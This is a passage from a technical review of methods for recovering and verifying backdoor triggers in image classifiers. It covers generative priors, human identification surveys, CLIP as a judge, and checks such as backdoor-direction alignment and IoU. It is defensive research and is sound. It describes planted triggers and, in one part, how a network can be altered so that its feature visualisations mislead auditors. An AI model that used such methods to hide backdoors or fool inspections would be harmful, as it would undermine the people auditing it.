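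The last experiment replaced the diffusion model trained on ImageNet with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the NRQM score hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. Their scores probably understate the distortion, because a sharp picture of a face can score well on image quality while showing nothing of a tennis ball. Mirzaei and colleagues also swapped diffusion models, but they measured detection, which doesn't require the picture to show the right thing.

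### Can a generative prior show a trigger?

Sun and Kolter argue that a generator cannot produce the trigger because it has not seen the backdoor during training, which is the case $p=0$ in the formula. They are nearly always right about artificial triggers when the generator is a GAN with fixed weights, since its latent vectors can produce only a small fraction of all possible images. A diffusion model that adds random noise during sampling gives every image some probability in principle. Recovery then depends on how rare the trigger is and whether the search finds noise or a look-alike before the trigger. SmoothInv's denoiser erased a patch of Gaussian noise, which shows that the probability can be too small to help.

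Their argument is also mainly about generators that draw a named class. Nothing in its training would lead such a generator to draw a fork when asked for cicadas, because its training photographs were correctly labelled. Sun and Kolter considered steering a generator with the backdoored classifier instead, but dismissed training a custom generator as impractical. Mirzaei and colleagues avoid that training by steering a ready-made diffusion model.

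In theory, steering can work surprisingly well when the trigger is a natural object. Let $s$ be the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to "cicada", and let $\beta=1$. The formula becomes $q(x)\propto p(x)f_t(x)$, which by Bayes' rule is the distribution of images that the classifier would label as cicadas. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one photograph in 1,000 shows a fork and one in 10,000 a cicada, and that the classifier gives "cicada" an average probability of 0.3 for forks and 0.9 for cicadas. Forks would then outnumber cicadas in $q$ by more than three to one, so the prior would help to reveal the backdoor. The prior would not help in this way if the trigger were an artificial sticker.

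Tagade and Rumbelow chose a weak prior for Prototype Generation because they feared sensible-looking artefacts. The formula shows why a strong prior can hardly avoid them. Split a picture into an object $a$ and a background $b$, and suppose the classifier responds only to the object. Then

$$q(a,b) \propto p(a)\,e^{\beta s(a)}\;p(b\mid a).$$

The background depends only on the prior. If forks usually lie on plates, the method draws plates under its forks, and increasing the guidance strength $\beta$ won't remove them. With a weak prior, the background would more likely be a vague texture that nobody would mistake for evidence about the trigger.

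A weak prior leaves more of the interpretation to the viewer, though. In the 2024 competition, Tagade and Rumbelow mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. Weakening the prior also doesn't stop the target class's natural features from hiding the trigger, because a cicada strongly activates "cicada" under any prior. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues suggest that such weak priors may be particularly good for uncommon features. This is plausible, but the competition didn't test it because all four secret triggers were everyday objects.

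Görgün and colleagues also worry about generators, and write that more research is needed to keep diffusion models from adding their own artefacts. Their alternative, VITAL, matches the internal features of real images. Its pictures sometimes look like Manet's paintings but can still be readable. For a ResNet-50, CLIP identified the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of MACO's pictures. The ResNet-50 itself assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's.

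The looser prior did worse on both readability and faithfulness. This is possible because the trade-off applies only to methods that can't improve one without sacrificing the other. The result also means that readability doesn't require photorealism. However, VITAL's clean reference images are still an obstacle when the trigger is a planted fork.

Mirzaei and colleagues defend generative priors because an unconstrained search can return adversarial noise. Such noise is faithful to the classifier, but like the leaf in the toy example, it misleads a defender who is looking for a planted trigger. DISTIL detected backdoors much better with its diffusion model than without it, which supports their case. But this result doesn't address Tagade and Rumbelow's objection, because a score can separate clean from backdoored models even if half of the recovered image came from the prior.

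These positions conflict less than they seem, because each concerns a different kind of trigger or a different use of the result. Sun and Kolter worked with coloured patches and single pixels, and the competition used everyday objects. A defender doesn't know in advance which kind to expect. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods that impose different priors. They found it hard to predict which method would succeed on which trojan. Showing people the pictures from all nine of their methods together gave the best overall result, though the advantage was not statistically significant.

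Combining methods should help most when their priors have little in common. If a fork appears both in an image from BigGAN and in one from a search whose prior wasn't learnt from photographs, it probably didn't come from either prior. Agreement between two generators trained on ImageNet is weaker evidence, because both may have learnt to put forks on plates.

A defender could also change the prior. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the model uses, and say that the reference distribution need not consist of natural images. To look for triggers, a defender could train the diffusion model on photographs, one in 1,000 of which carries an artificial sticker. If one sticker in 1,000 is a green star like the attacker's, the star's probability in the toy example rises from $10^{-12}$ to about $10^{-6}$, and the star overtakes the leaf at a guidance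 strength of 0.7 instead of 2.6. None of the papers discussed here tests this approach, and it would help only with the kinds of trigger that the defender thought to include.

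## Whether people can identify triggers from the visualisations

Papers on trigger inversion usually show a few recovered triggers and let readers judge how clear they are. In 2023, Casper and colleagues asked 1,000 people instead. Their benchmark is the ResNet-50 they had planted 12 trojans in. The triggers are four patches (a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry), four styles (jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain) and four everyday objects (a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut).

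### The 2023 survey

The study compared nine methods. Three use BigGAN. RFLA-Perturb perturbs the generator's activations, RFLA-Gen finetunes its weights, and SNAFUE replaces the synthetic patches with real images. The other six, which search pixel space, are TABOR, adversarial patches, and four visualisation methods (Fourier and CPPN, each applied to either the target class's output or inner neurons).

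All nine methods were given the correct target class. Where a backdoor was limited to one source class, the methods that alter photographs also used photographs of that class.

For each trigger, a participant saw a method's ten best pictures and chose which of eight options they resembled. The options were images for patches and styles, and words for objects. Someone guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods together. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check.

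The last column below gives the published averages, and the other columns average the published rates for each type of trigger.

| Correct answers (%) | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| CPPN, target class | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
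| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, target class | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| All methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The three methods that use BigGAN have the highest averages, but their lead comes from the everyday objects. On the eight patch and style triggers, CPPN pictures of the target class and adversarial patches both averaged about 33%, and RFLA-Perturb averaged 31%. The learnt prior therefore helped people mainly when the trigger was something that often appears in photographs, and otherwise did no better than a hand-written prior.

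Casper and colleagues put the standard error of each rate at no more than 5 percentage points, which follows from having 100 people per group. The small number of triggers adds more uncertainty. RFLA-Perturb beat the target-class CPPN by 10 points on average, but the gap varied so much between triggers that its standard error, treating the 12 as a sample, is also about 10 points, so another dozen triggers could easily reverse the order.

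### Differences between triggers

For the smiley, 97% of people chose correctly from the CPPN pictures and 62% from RFLA-Perturb's. For the green star, the figures were 73% for the CPPN, 37% for RFLA-Perturb and 4% for SNAFUE. For the fork, they were 98% for RFLA-Perturb and 1% for TABOR. The CPPN, a prior not trained on photographs, thus worked better for both artificial symbols, while BigGAN, the prior used by RFLA-Perturb, worked better for the fork.

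The type of prior doesn't explain all the results, though. RFLA-Gen uses BigGAN too, yet it failed on the fork. It also did much worse than RFLA-Perturb on the clownfish (10% against 93%) and much better on the strawberry (69% against 10%).

If a defender could pick the best method for each trigger, the average score would be 72%. People who saw the pictures from all nine methods scored only 49%, presumably because they also had to decide which pictures to rely on. For the doughnut trigger, 86% answered correctly when they saw only RFLA-Gen's pictures, but only 45% did when they saw the other methods' pictures as well. A defender who runs several methods on an unknown backdoor would face the same problem.

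Some of the lowest scores are too low to be explained by random guessing. Nobody recognised the jellybeans in the pictures from RFLA-Gen or SNAFUE. If 100 people guessed at random among eight options, the probability that all of them would be wrong is $(7/8)^{100}$, or less than one in 600,000. The pictures must have resembled one or more of the wrong options. A low identification rate can therefore mean that a picture is misleading rather than unreadable, which is arguably worse for an inspector.

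Identification rates don't rise with the strength of the backdoor either. People did best on the object triggers, which had by far the lowest attack success rates (ASRs), and worst on the style triggers, which had high ASRs.

### Why style triggers stayed hard

TABOR had the highest score for the jellybeans, at 45%, but this is probably not a real success. Casper and colleagues say its pictures essentially looked like random noise, and suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the alternatives. This is plausible, since jellybeans are a mass of small coloured spots.

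One reason for the difficulty is that methods that draw patches can't represent a change of style. But this can't fully explain it, because people still rarely found the right answer from the feature visualisations and the version of TABOR used for styles, both of which fill the entire image.

The other possible reason is that people can't easily identify a style even from a good picture. Elephant skin and wood grain have no distinctive outline, and the wrong options were images with similar colours or subjects. In their report on the 2024 competition, Casper and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies with the methods or the triggers.

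None of the ten groups judged real triggered photographs. A control group that did so could have helped to show whether the inversion methods or the test itself was at fault. If people couldn't match a photograph redrawn in wood grain to the picture of wood grain, even a perfect inversion method would fail the test.

### The 2024 competition

In September 2023, Casper and colleagues opened the benchmark to other researchers as the SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers asked 100 people the same kind of multiple-choice questions. An entry had to beat 49%, the score for all nine methods together.

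The report features four entries. RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, set a new record, beating the 49%. The competition's results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth.

The organisers judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic, but FEUD didn't win. The captions that Moore and Shriver published for FEUD are wrong for all four style triggers, which may explain this, since a more realistic picture of a dog doesn't help people choose jaguar fur as the trigger. TextCAVs came third without showing people any pictures.

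Entrants knew all 12 triggers in advance, so they could adjust their methods until the right objects appeared. The organisers also planted four secret triggers, which are a better test of discovery. Entrants had only one guess for each secret trigger and no list of options.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
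| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which is impressive because the backdoors were weak. The chair trigger made the classifier output "coho salmon" only 17.6% of the time, the lowest attack success rate of the four, but four of the five entries still identified it.

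These results measure something different from the survey, because the people guessing were researchers who knew their own methods well and could experiment with the classifier. That may explain why Prototype Generation found three of the four secret triggers despite coming last in the survey. An expert may learn to ignore the natural features of the target class in such pictures, while a member of the public is seeing pictures of this kind for the first time. The entrants also knew that all four secret triggers were natural objects, which a real defender would not know.

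In the competition report, Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods have helped people rediscover all the patch and object triggers. This is fair for the methods taken together, because the best method for each of these eight triggers scored between 69% and 100% in the 2023 survey, but the best method often differed between triggers.

### What the questions reward

A multiple-choice question supplies the answer. Suppose a fraction $k$ of people recognise the trigger and the rest guess at random among the eight options. The share of correct answers is then

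$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{8p-1}{7}.$$

Correcting for random guessing among the eight options lowers RFLA-Perturb's 47% to about 39%. Even that may overstate how often people recognised the trigger, because they can often rule out some options. Someone who rules out four wrong options and guesses among the other four will be right a quarter of the time without recognising anything.

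*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) measured a similar effect in a common test for ordinary networks. In that test, people see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. The study replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature, so people should have scored at chance (50%). They scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the feature was not.

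The effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of the two networks. An earlier study had scored the ResNet-50 at 83% and the transformer at 80%, but the transformer is about 26 points above its new baseline and the ResNet-50 about 23 points above its own. The trojan surveys have no such baseline, since no group judged pictures made without information about the trigger.

The difficulty of a trojan question also depends on the wrong options it offers. For the fork, these were a car, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a tap and a stapler. A picture of a spoon would probably have led many people to choose "fork", which the survey would have counted as a success. For the doughnut, all seven wrong options were baked goods, including a croissant and a muffin, so people needed a much more exact picture. RFLA-Perturb's scores of 98% for the fork and 61% for the doughnut may partly reflect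 this difference.

The choice of triggers matters at least as much. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the public could easily recognise, which makes sense for a test of tools meant to help people. But this choice favours methods with a strong prior, because a generator trained on photographs is good at drawing recognisable things. When the organisers announced the competition, they said they expected heavily constrained pictures to do well for this reason.

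BigGAN had learnt from ImageNet to generate close relatives of at least five of the 12 triggers. The researchers made sure that none of the object triggers was itself an ImageNet class, but ImageNet has classes for Granny Smith apples, cheeseburgers and bagels. It also has classes for strawberries and "anemone fish", the family name for clownfish. A benchmark of checkerboards, random coloured squares and slight warps would probably have produced a very different ranking, although people might have struggled to answer the questions at all.

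Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be sensitive to the survey design and the small set of triggers. They also point out that classifiers tend to learn planted trojans very strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding an ordinary flaw. They don't regard failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is useless.

### CLIP as a judge

Surveys are slow and expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried CLIP as an automatic judge. If $u$ is CLIP's representation of a recovered picture and $v_j$ that of option $j$, CLIP's confidence in that option is

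$$P_j = \frac{e^{\tau \cos(u,v_j)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{8} e^{\tau \cos(u,v_i)}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that determines how strongly CLIP favours the closest match. For most methods, they averaged the confidence in the correct option over the ten pictures. For inner neurons, they used only the picture that CLIP classified most confidently, since each picture showed a different neuron.

CLIP did poorly as a substitute for people. Its average confidence for RFLA-Perturb, the best single method in the human survey, was 6%, which is worse than guessing. Its highest average, 21%, was for Fourier pictures of the target class, with which people did no better than chance. Across the nine methods, the correlation between the human and CLIP averages is about −0.85, so a researcher who chose methods by their CLIP averages would tend to pick those that helped people least.

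For the sandwich trigger, CLIP had 87% confidence in the correct answer from a Fourier picture of an inner neuron, while only 10% of people chose it. With SNAFUE's natural images, 96% of people chose correctly, but CLIP's average confidence was 15%. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because people could look for what ten pictures had in common, while CLIP judged them one at a time. That hardly explains CLIP's high confidence in pictures that people couldn't interpret.

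Casper and colleagues also tried to automate describing SNAFUE's pictures for ordinary classifier errors. They used BLIP to caption the images and ChatGPT (version 3.5) to summarise what the captions had in common. This worked for sets of cats and children. For a set of images with parallel bars, the summary gave no clear common theme, because the captions described the objects and left out the pattern. This would be a serious problem for a texture trigger or a small geometric one.

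### Newer models and newer studies

These surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and CLIP and that version of ChatGPT are now old. Current vision-language models can take several images as input and answer questions about them, and their answers match people's much more often.

The two AI raters in the DINOv3 study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, both rated EnergyDPS best, as the human raters did, but differed on the other two methods. GPT-5.4 rated MACO and DiffExplainer about equally (2.09 and 2.14 out of 4), in line with the human averages, while Gemini rated MACO clearly higher (2.57 against 1.90). Nobody knows the correct description of a DINOv3 feature, so the study can show agreement about clarity but not whether any of the raters were right.

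*DifFRACT* (2026), an interpretability study of image generators, tested an AI judge more directly by having a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, label images that people had already labelled. In four of the five experiments with three human annotators, the model agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with one another. It was less reliable on some finer judgements. In a set of 85 images, the human annotator marked a reflection as having disappeared in 44, and the model did so in 16. In another experiment, a difference of 7.9 points under the human labels shrank to 2.5 under the model's and was no longer statistically significant.

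Such a model would probably judge recovered triggers far better than CLIP did. The 2023 survey provides more than 100 human identification rates to check it against, one for each combination of method and trigger. The comparison would need to include people's wrong answers, because a model that always recognises the fork would poorly predict the answers of people who were misled by the picture.

Recent studies with people have examined ordinary features, and there doesn't seem to be a newer survey of this size on planted triggers. But Colin and colleagues used a better test, which gave people no list of options and so prevented them from finding the answer by elimination. They analysed responses from 377 people who saw a synthetic picture of a feature, nine photographs that activated it and heatmaps showing where. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected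 the feature to appear, while others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a widely used vision network, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet of the six networks in the study, DINOv2 came last both for predicting where features appear and for agreement between people's descriptions. An inspector's certainty that a recovered trigger shows a fork may therefore be a poor predictor of whether other inspectors would see one.

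A backdoor survey could also let participants answer in their own words. Judges who don't know which method made the pictures would then compare each answer with the planted trigger. For a fork, they might count "cutlery" as partly right and "insect" as wrong. This would still favour triggers that are easy to name, so a warp or a nine-pixel pattern needs a task that doesn't depend on words.

In a 2020 study by Sun and colleagues, 15 people also constructed triggers from what they saw, and the researchers measured the triggers' ASRs. On poisoned classifiers, the group with denoised smoothing made much more effective triggers than the other groups. A participant could succeed by copying a patch of colour without being able to say what it was. The groups were very small, but constructing a trigger is closer to a defender's work than choosing from a list, and the score comes from the classifier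 itself.

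## Checking that a recovered image shows the real backdoor

Even if every inspector sees a fork in a recovered trigger, the classifier may be responding to something else in the image. A high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't rule this out, because adversarial noise and ordinary features of the target class can also change the classifier's prediction.

A stricter threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues describe ODSCAN, an inversion method for object detectors. Adversarial patches can reach an ASR above 50% in clean detectors. In backdoored detectors that respond only to the exact planted pattern, the triggers ODSCAN recovered often reached only 50% to 70%. Because these ranges overlap, ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in each object.

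### Many patterns can set off one backdoor

A recovered trigger can also set off the real backdoor and still look nothing like the planted trigger. In March 2026, Abad and colleagues called such patterns alternative triggers. Almost any practical backdoor must have some. For example, if a white square still works after image compression, many slightly different squares must work too. They also claim, more surprisingly, that a network turns very different pixel patterns into similar internal features, so a pattern with no visible square can have the same effect.

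They tested this on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers that they had repaired with two published methods. The repairs cut the planted triggers' ASR to between 8% and 21%, close to the 10% expected by chance. New patterns still sent 63% to 87% of images to the target class. (The paper's headline figure is above 90%, but its results for these two repairs don't reach that.)

Abad and colleagues don't report a control that runs the same search on classifiers that never had a backdoor. Ordinary adversarial perturbations often work on such classifiers too, so some of the 63% to 87% may not come from a surviving backdoor. The patterns also differ from image to image, and the paper leaves finding one alternative trigger for all images to future work.

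The general finding is still plausible because it agrees with the Neural Cleanse tests, where one planted trigger kept working after the recovered trigger had mostly stopped. A defender can therefore detect a backdoor without finding the exact planted trigger, but can't conclude that a classifier is safe just because the recovered trigger no longer works.

Finding the target class by looking at which class the classifier's mistakes favour is not a reliable alternative. Sun, Li and colleagues identified the target class of backdoored CLIP models this way in *InverTune*. But in the CIFAR-10 classifiers, perturbations that merely pushed images away from their correct class seldom moved them to the backdoor's target class. For the warping attack, only 1.03% of images reached it.

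### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues also offer a way to test whether a pattern uses the backdoor. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the classifier's internal features for image $x$, in their case the 512 numbers that feed the final layer. They average these features over correctly classified clean images, then over the same images with the planted trigger. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

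$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

To check that this direction matters, they moved the features of 100 clean images along $d$ without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the planted trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

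If $x'$ is the image with a recovered trigger added, its alignment with the backdoor is

$$a(x) = \frac{\big(\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\big)\cdot d}{\lVert \varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\rVert}.$$

An alignment of 1 means the recovered trigger moves the features in exactly the backdoor direction, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. Suppose there are only two features, the target class gives them weights of 1 and 0.5, and the backdoor direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. A recovered trigger that shifts the features by (3, 4) and one that shifts them by (6, −2) each raise the target's score by 5. The ASR might not distinguish them, but their alignments are 1 and about 0.32.

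An image can have a high alignment without showing the real backdoor, because $d$ may also contain ordinary features of the target class. The planted trigger makes the classifier assign a cat to class 0, so it probably moves the cat's features towards those of real class 0 images. An ordinary picture of class 0 could then have a fairly high alignment too. The alignment of real photographs from the target class would be a sensible baseline. In the experiments, a plain adversarial search also moved the features along $d$, though less than a search that rewarded such movement. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor can be reached in many ways, but it could also mean that the direction isn't specific to the backdoor.

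Researchers who plant their own backdoors can use this test, but a defender in the field can't, because computing $d$ requires the planted trigger. The test would suit generative priors well, because an image that activates the backdoor can get a good score even if it looks different from the planted trigger.

### Measuring likeness to the planted trigger

Researchers who know the planted trigger can also measure how closely the recovered one resembles it. For patches, one measure is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the area $M$ that the planted trigger covers with the estimated area $\hat M$:

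$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap \hat M|}{|M \cup \hat M|}.$$

If the real trigger and the estimate are both 8 × 8 pixel squares and the estimate is four pixels too far left, they share 32 pixels and together cover 96, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 33%.

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used this measure, as Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. In one track, every classifier had a backdoor triggered by a rectangular patch, and entrants had to predict the patch's position and shape. They had 500 networks with known answers to learn from and were tested on 1,000 others. The best entry averaged 28.4%, while the baselines Neural Cleanse and MNTD averaged 6.6% and 5.5%.

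The same challenge had tracks for detecting backdoored networks and predicting their target classes. The winners achieved an AUC of 99.98% for detection and an accuracy of 98.6% for target prediction. A defender can therefore know almost certainly that a network has a backdoor and which class it targets, but still have a poor idea of the trigger.

Mazeika and colleagues warn that perfect overlap may be an unreasonable goal if a network responds to several triggers. They reduced this problem by training their backdoored networks to behave normally when a trigger was slightly wrong. Most backdoored networks have not had this training, so a low IoU is harder to interpret.

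IoU also ignores the patch's contents. If a method recovered the checkerboard trigger that Qiao and colleagues planted, but with black and white swapped, the IoU would be 100% although every pixel is wrong. IoU makes little sense for a warp, where it would be better to apply the planted and recovered warps to the same images and compare the whole results.

### Trying the trigger on other images

A defender who doesn't know the planted trigger can test the recovered one on clean images that the search didn't use, as SmoothInv's transfer test and DISTIL's strength score do. This test rules out noise that works on only a single picture, but not universal adversarial perturbations or natural features. A correct trigger can also fail the test if the backdoor is limited to one source class and the test images come from other classes.

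Another check is to change the patch's contents. The TrojAI test team optimised patches for traffic-sign classifiers, then replaced them with black patches, random noise or pictures of unfamiliar signs. When the patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, noise and unfamiliar signs almost always had an ASR below 10%. Black patches sometimes did better, presumably because they hid an important part of the sign. The optimised patches always worked best. If a black patch works as well as a recovered trigger, the recovered picture probably contributes little to the attack's success.

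### Comparing the suspect with clean classifiers

To check whether a recovered trigger exploits an ordinary weakness, a defender can try it on a clean classifier trained for the same task. If it works equally well there, it is poor evidence of a backdoor. This check requires a clean classifier, as RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs do, and a defender may not have one. Clean classifiers also differ from each other, so it is better to test the trigger on several.

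The TrojAI team ran the patch search on clean and backdoored classifiers, five times for each. Reese and colleagues report that the typical ASR was similar in the two groups and slightly lower for the backdoored classifiers. But only backdoored classifiers had many small patches with a very high ASR. Among patches with an ASR above 80% on a source class with a planted trigger, 73% made the classifier label the signs as the class the attacker had chosen. Most of these patches also looked like the planted polygon. A defender who ran the search once and looked at an average result could easily have missed the backdoor.

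Detectors can also report backdoors in clean classifiers. In most TrojAI rounds up to the twelfth, 4% to 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These models tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean ones, though not in every round. The team had suspected that such models contained natural weaknesses resembling backdoors, but did not show that these weaknesses caused the false alarms.

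Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether visualisations can separate unusual models from normal ones. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet, identical except for their random starting points. They compared these with 24 unusual ones, of which six had backdoors. Others relied on a misleading cue, had seen training photographs with blurred faces, or had never seen one of the classes. If $z$ is the suspect model's visualisation of an image and $z_i$ is the one from normal model $i$, the anomaly score is

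$$A = \frac{\text{average of } D(z,z_i)}{\text{average of } D(z_i,z_j) \text{ over pairs of normal models}},$$

where $D$ measures how different two pictures look. If the normal models' pictures differ by 0.2 on average and the suspect's differs from them by 0.3, the score is 1.5. They averaged the scores over 50 ordinary test photographs and counted a model as detected if its score was higher than that of every normal model.

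Four of the five methods make heatmaps showing which parts of an image affect the classifier's answer. The fifth, Caricatures, is a form of feature visualisation that draws a new picture exaggerating what one layer of the network responds to in a given photograph. The table gives the number of models each method detected.

| Method | Backdoor (6 models) | Misleading cue (4) | Blurred faces or missing class (4) |
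|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Caricatures of photographs that didn't contain the trigger detected every backdoored model. These caricatures were evidently unusual in some way, but an inspector couldn't necessarily have learnt the trigger from them. Some of what made them unusual may have come from how the researchers trained the backdoored models rather than from the backdoor itself.

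Denain and Steinhardt then included images with the trigger and tested whether the anomaly score could pick them out. The heatmap methods did this almost perfectly for backdoors, with AUCs of 94% to 100%. For Caricatures, AUCs were often close to chance in the earlier layers and ranged from 69% to 93% in the deepest one. Integrated Gradients had detected only one backdoored model from ordinary photographs, but it was very good at picking out triggered images. However, this test requires triggered images, which a defender who is still looking for the trigger doesn't have.

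The audit used an automatic measure of difference instead of human inspectors. It covered no methods based on generative priors, but its design would work for those methods too. A researcher could recover triggers from a suspect classifier and a dozen clean ones, then check whether the suspect classifier's images stand out from the normal variation among the clean classifiers' images.

### Comparing activity inside the network

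Without a clean classifier, a defender can still compare a recovered trigger with the natural differences between two classes. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, Ex-Ray. It takes clean images from a source class and a target class, say cats and dogs, and looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between the classes makes the network classify the cats as dogs and the dogs as cats. These neurons represent the natural difference between the classes.

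Ex-Ray repeats the process with plain cats and cats carrying the recovered trigger. If it finds largely the same neurons, it treats the trigger as a natural feature. For instance, a recovered patch that looks like a dog's nose would probably activate neurons that already separate dogs from cats, while a planted green star should mostly activate other neurons. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS, another detector, by 17% to 41%. Ex-Ray needs clean images of both classes, and it could wrongly dismiss a planted trigger that resembles the target class.

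Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used internal activity to test feature visualisation on Inception-V1, an ordinary image classifier that had not been tampered with. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network recognises in real cats, it should activate similar neurons to photographs of cats in the layers before the output. For each layer, they measured the correlation between the activations for the visualisation and those for real photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

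In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning the network processed a visualisation of a cat about as differently from photographs of cats as it did photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

For backdoors, whether this test is useful depends on the trigger. If someone claims that a recovered picture shows a fork, it should activate many of the same neurons as photographs of forks. But a white square isn't a natural image, so even a perfect picture of it might fail the test. It would need to be compared with images containing the planted square, which only researchers have.

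Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations show almost anything, including the Mona Lisa. In one case, the alteration reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They advise against relying on feature visualisation to audit another party's model. This matters for backdoors because the defender often gets the classifier from someone they don't trust.

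A theoretical result in the same paper applies even to honest suppliers. Suppose a perfect visualisation shows the images that activate a neuron most and least, along with both activation values. Without stronger assumptions about the neuron, this doesn't guarantee a useful prediction for any other image. A neuron that responds strongly only to one particular picture of a fork could have the same visualisation as a neuron that responds strongly to almost everything. The theorem allows for very odd functions, and real networks may be more regular. A defender can also run the classifier on more images, which the theorem doesn't take into account. Visualisations are therefore best used to form a hypothesis, with other evidence used to confirm it.

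### Testing a named object on photographs

The most direct way to confirm a natural-object trigger is to test the classifier on real photographs with and without the object. Reese and colleagues describe a statistical test for natural weaknesses that would also work here. It holds the true class fixed, changes one attribute and compares the classifier's error rates. Their example is a classifier that has learnt to associate sports fields with schools, so it mistakes a military base that has a football pitch for a school.

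Suppose a defender suspects that forks lead to "cicada". Let $p_1$ be the share of $n_1$ photographs with a fork that the classifier assigns to that class, and $p_0$ the share of $n_0$ similar photographs without one. If $p$ is the share over both groups together, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_1-p_0}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}.$$

If the classifier labels 60 of 200 photographs with forks (30%) and 6 of 200 without (3%) as "cicada", $z$ is about 7.3. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance, even though the fork fails to produce the label in 70% of the photographs that contain it.

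The photographs must otherwise be similar, or the defender may measure the effect of plates instead of forks. Pasting the same fork onto photographs avoids this problem but adds unnatural edges and may cover important parts of the scene. The test also shows only that forks affect the classifier's answer, not why, so the defender still needs the comparison with clean classifiers.

### When is a feature a backdoor?

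Even a clear effect that clean classifiers don't share may not prove tampering. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in the ImageNet training data and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to another image then made the trained classifier more likely to answer "cat". An untampered dataset could have produced the same association if it contained many cats in hats.

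They also point to features that work like triggers although no one has altered the data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". These examples are less convincing than the hat, because a picture with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball, and antlers are evidence of a deer. Still, they show that a small addition with a large effect isn't necessarily a backdoor.

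By this argument, every check, including those above, must depend on some assumption, though a defender can choose a more reasonable one. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Comparison with clean classifiers assumes that a natural feature would appear in them too, which may be false if their training photographs came from a different source. Ex-Ray assumes that a planted trigger uses different neurons from the natural difference between classes.

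Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the average output for examples with a certain feature when the training data contain exactly $k$ other examples of it. The feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k),$$

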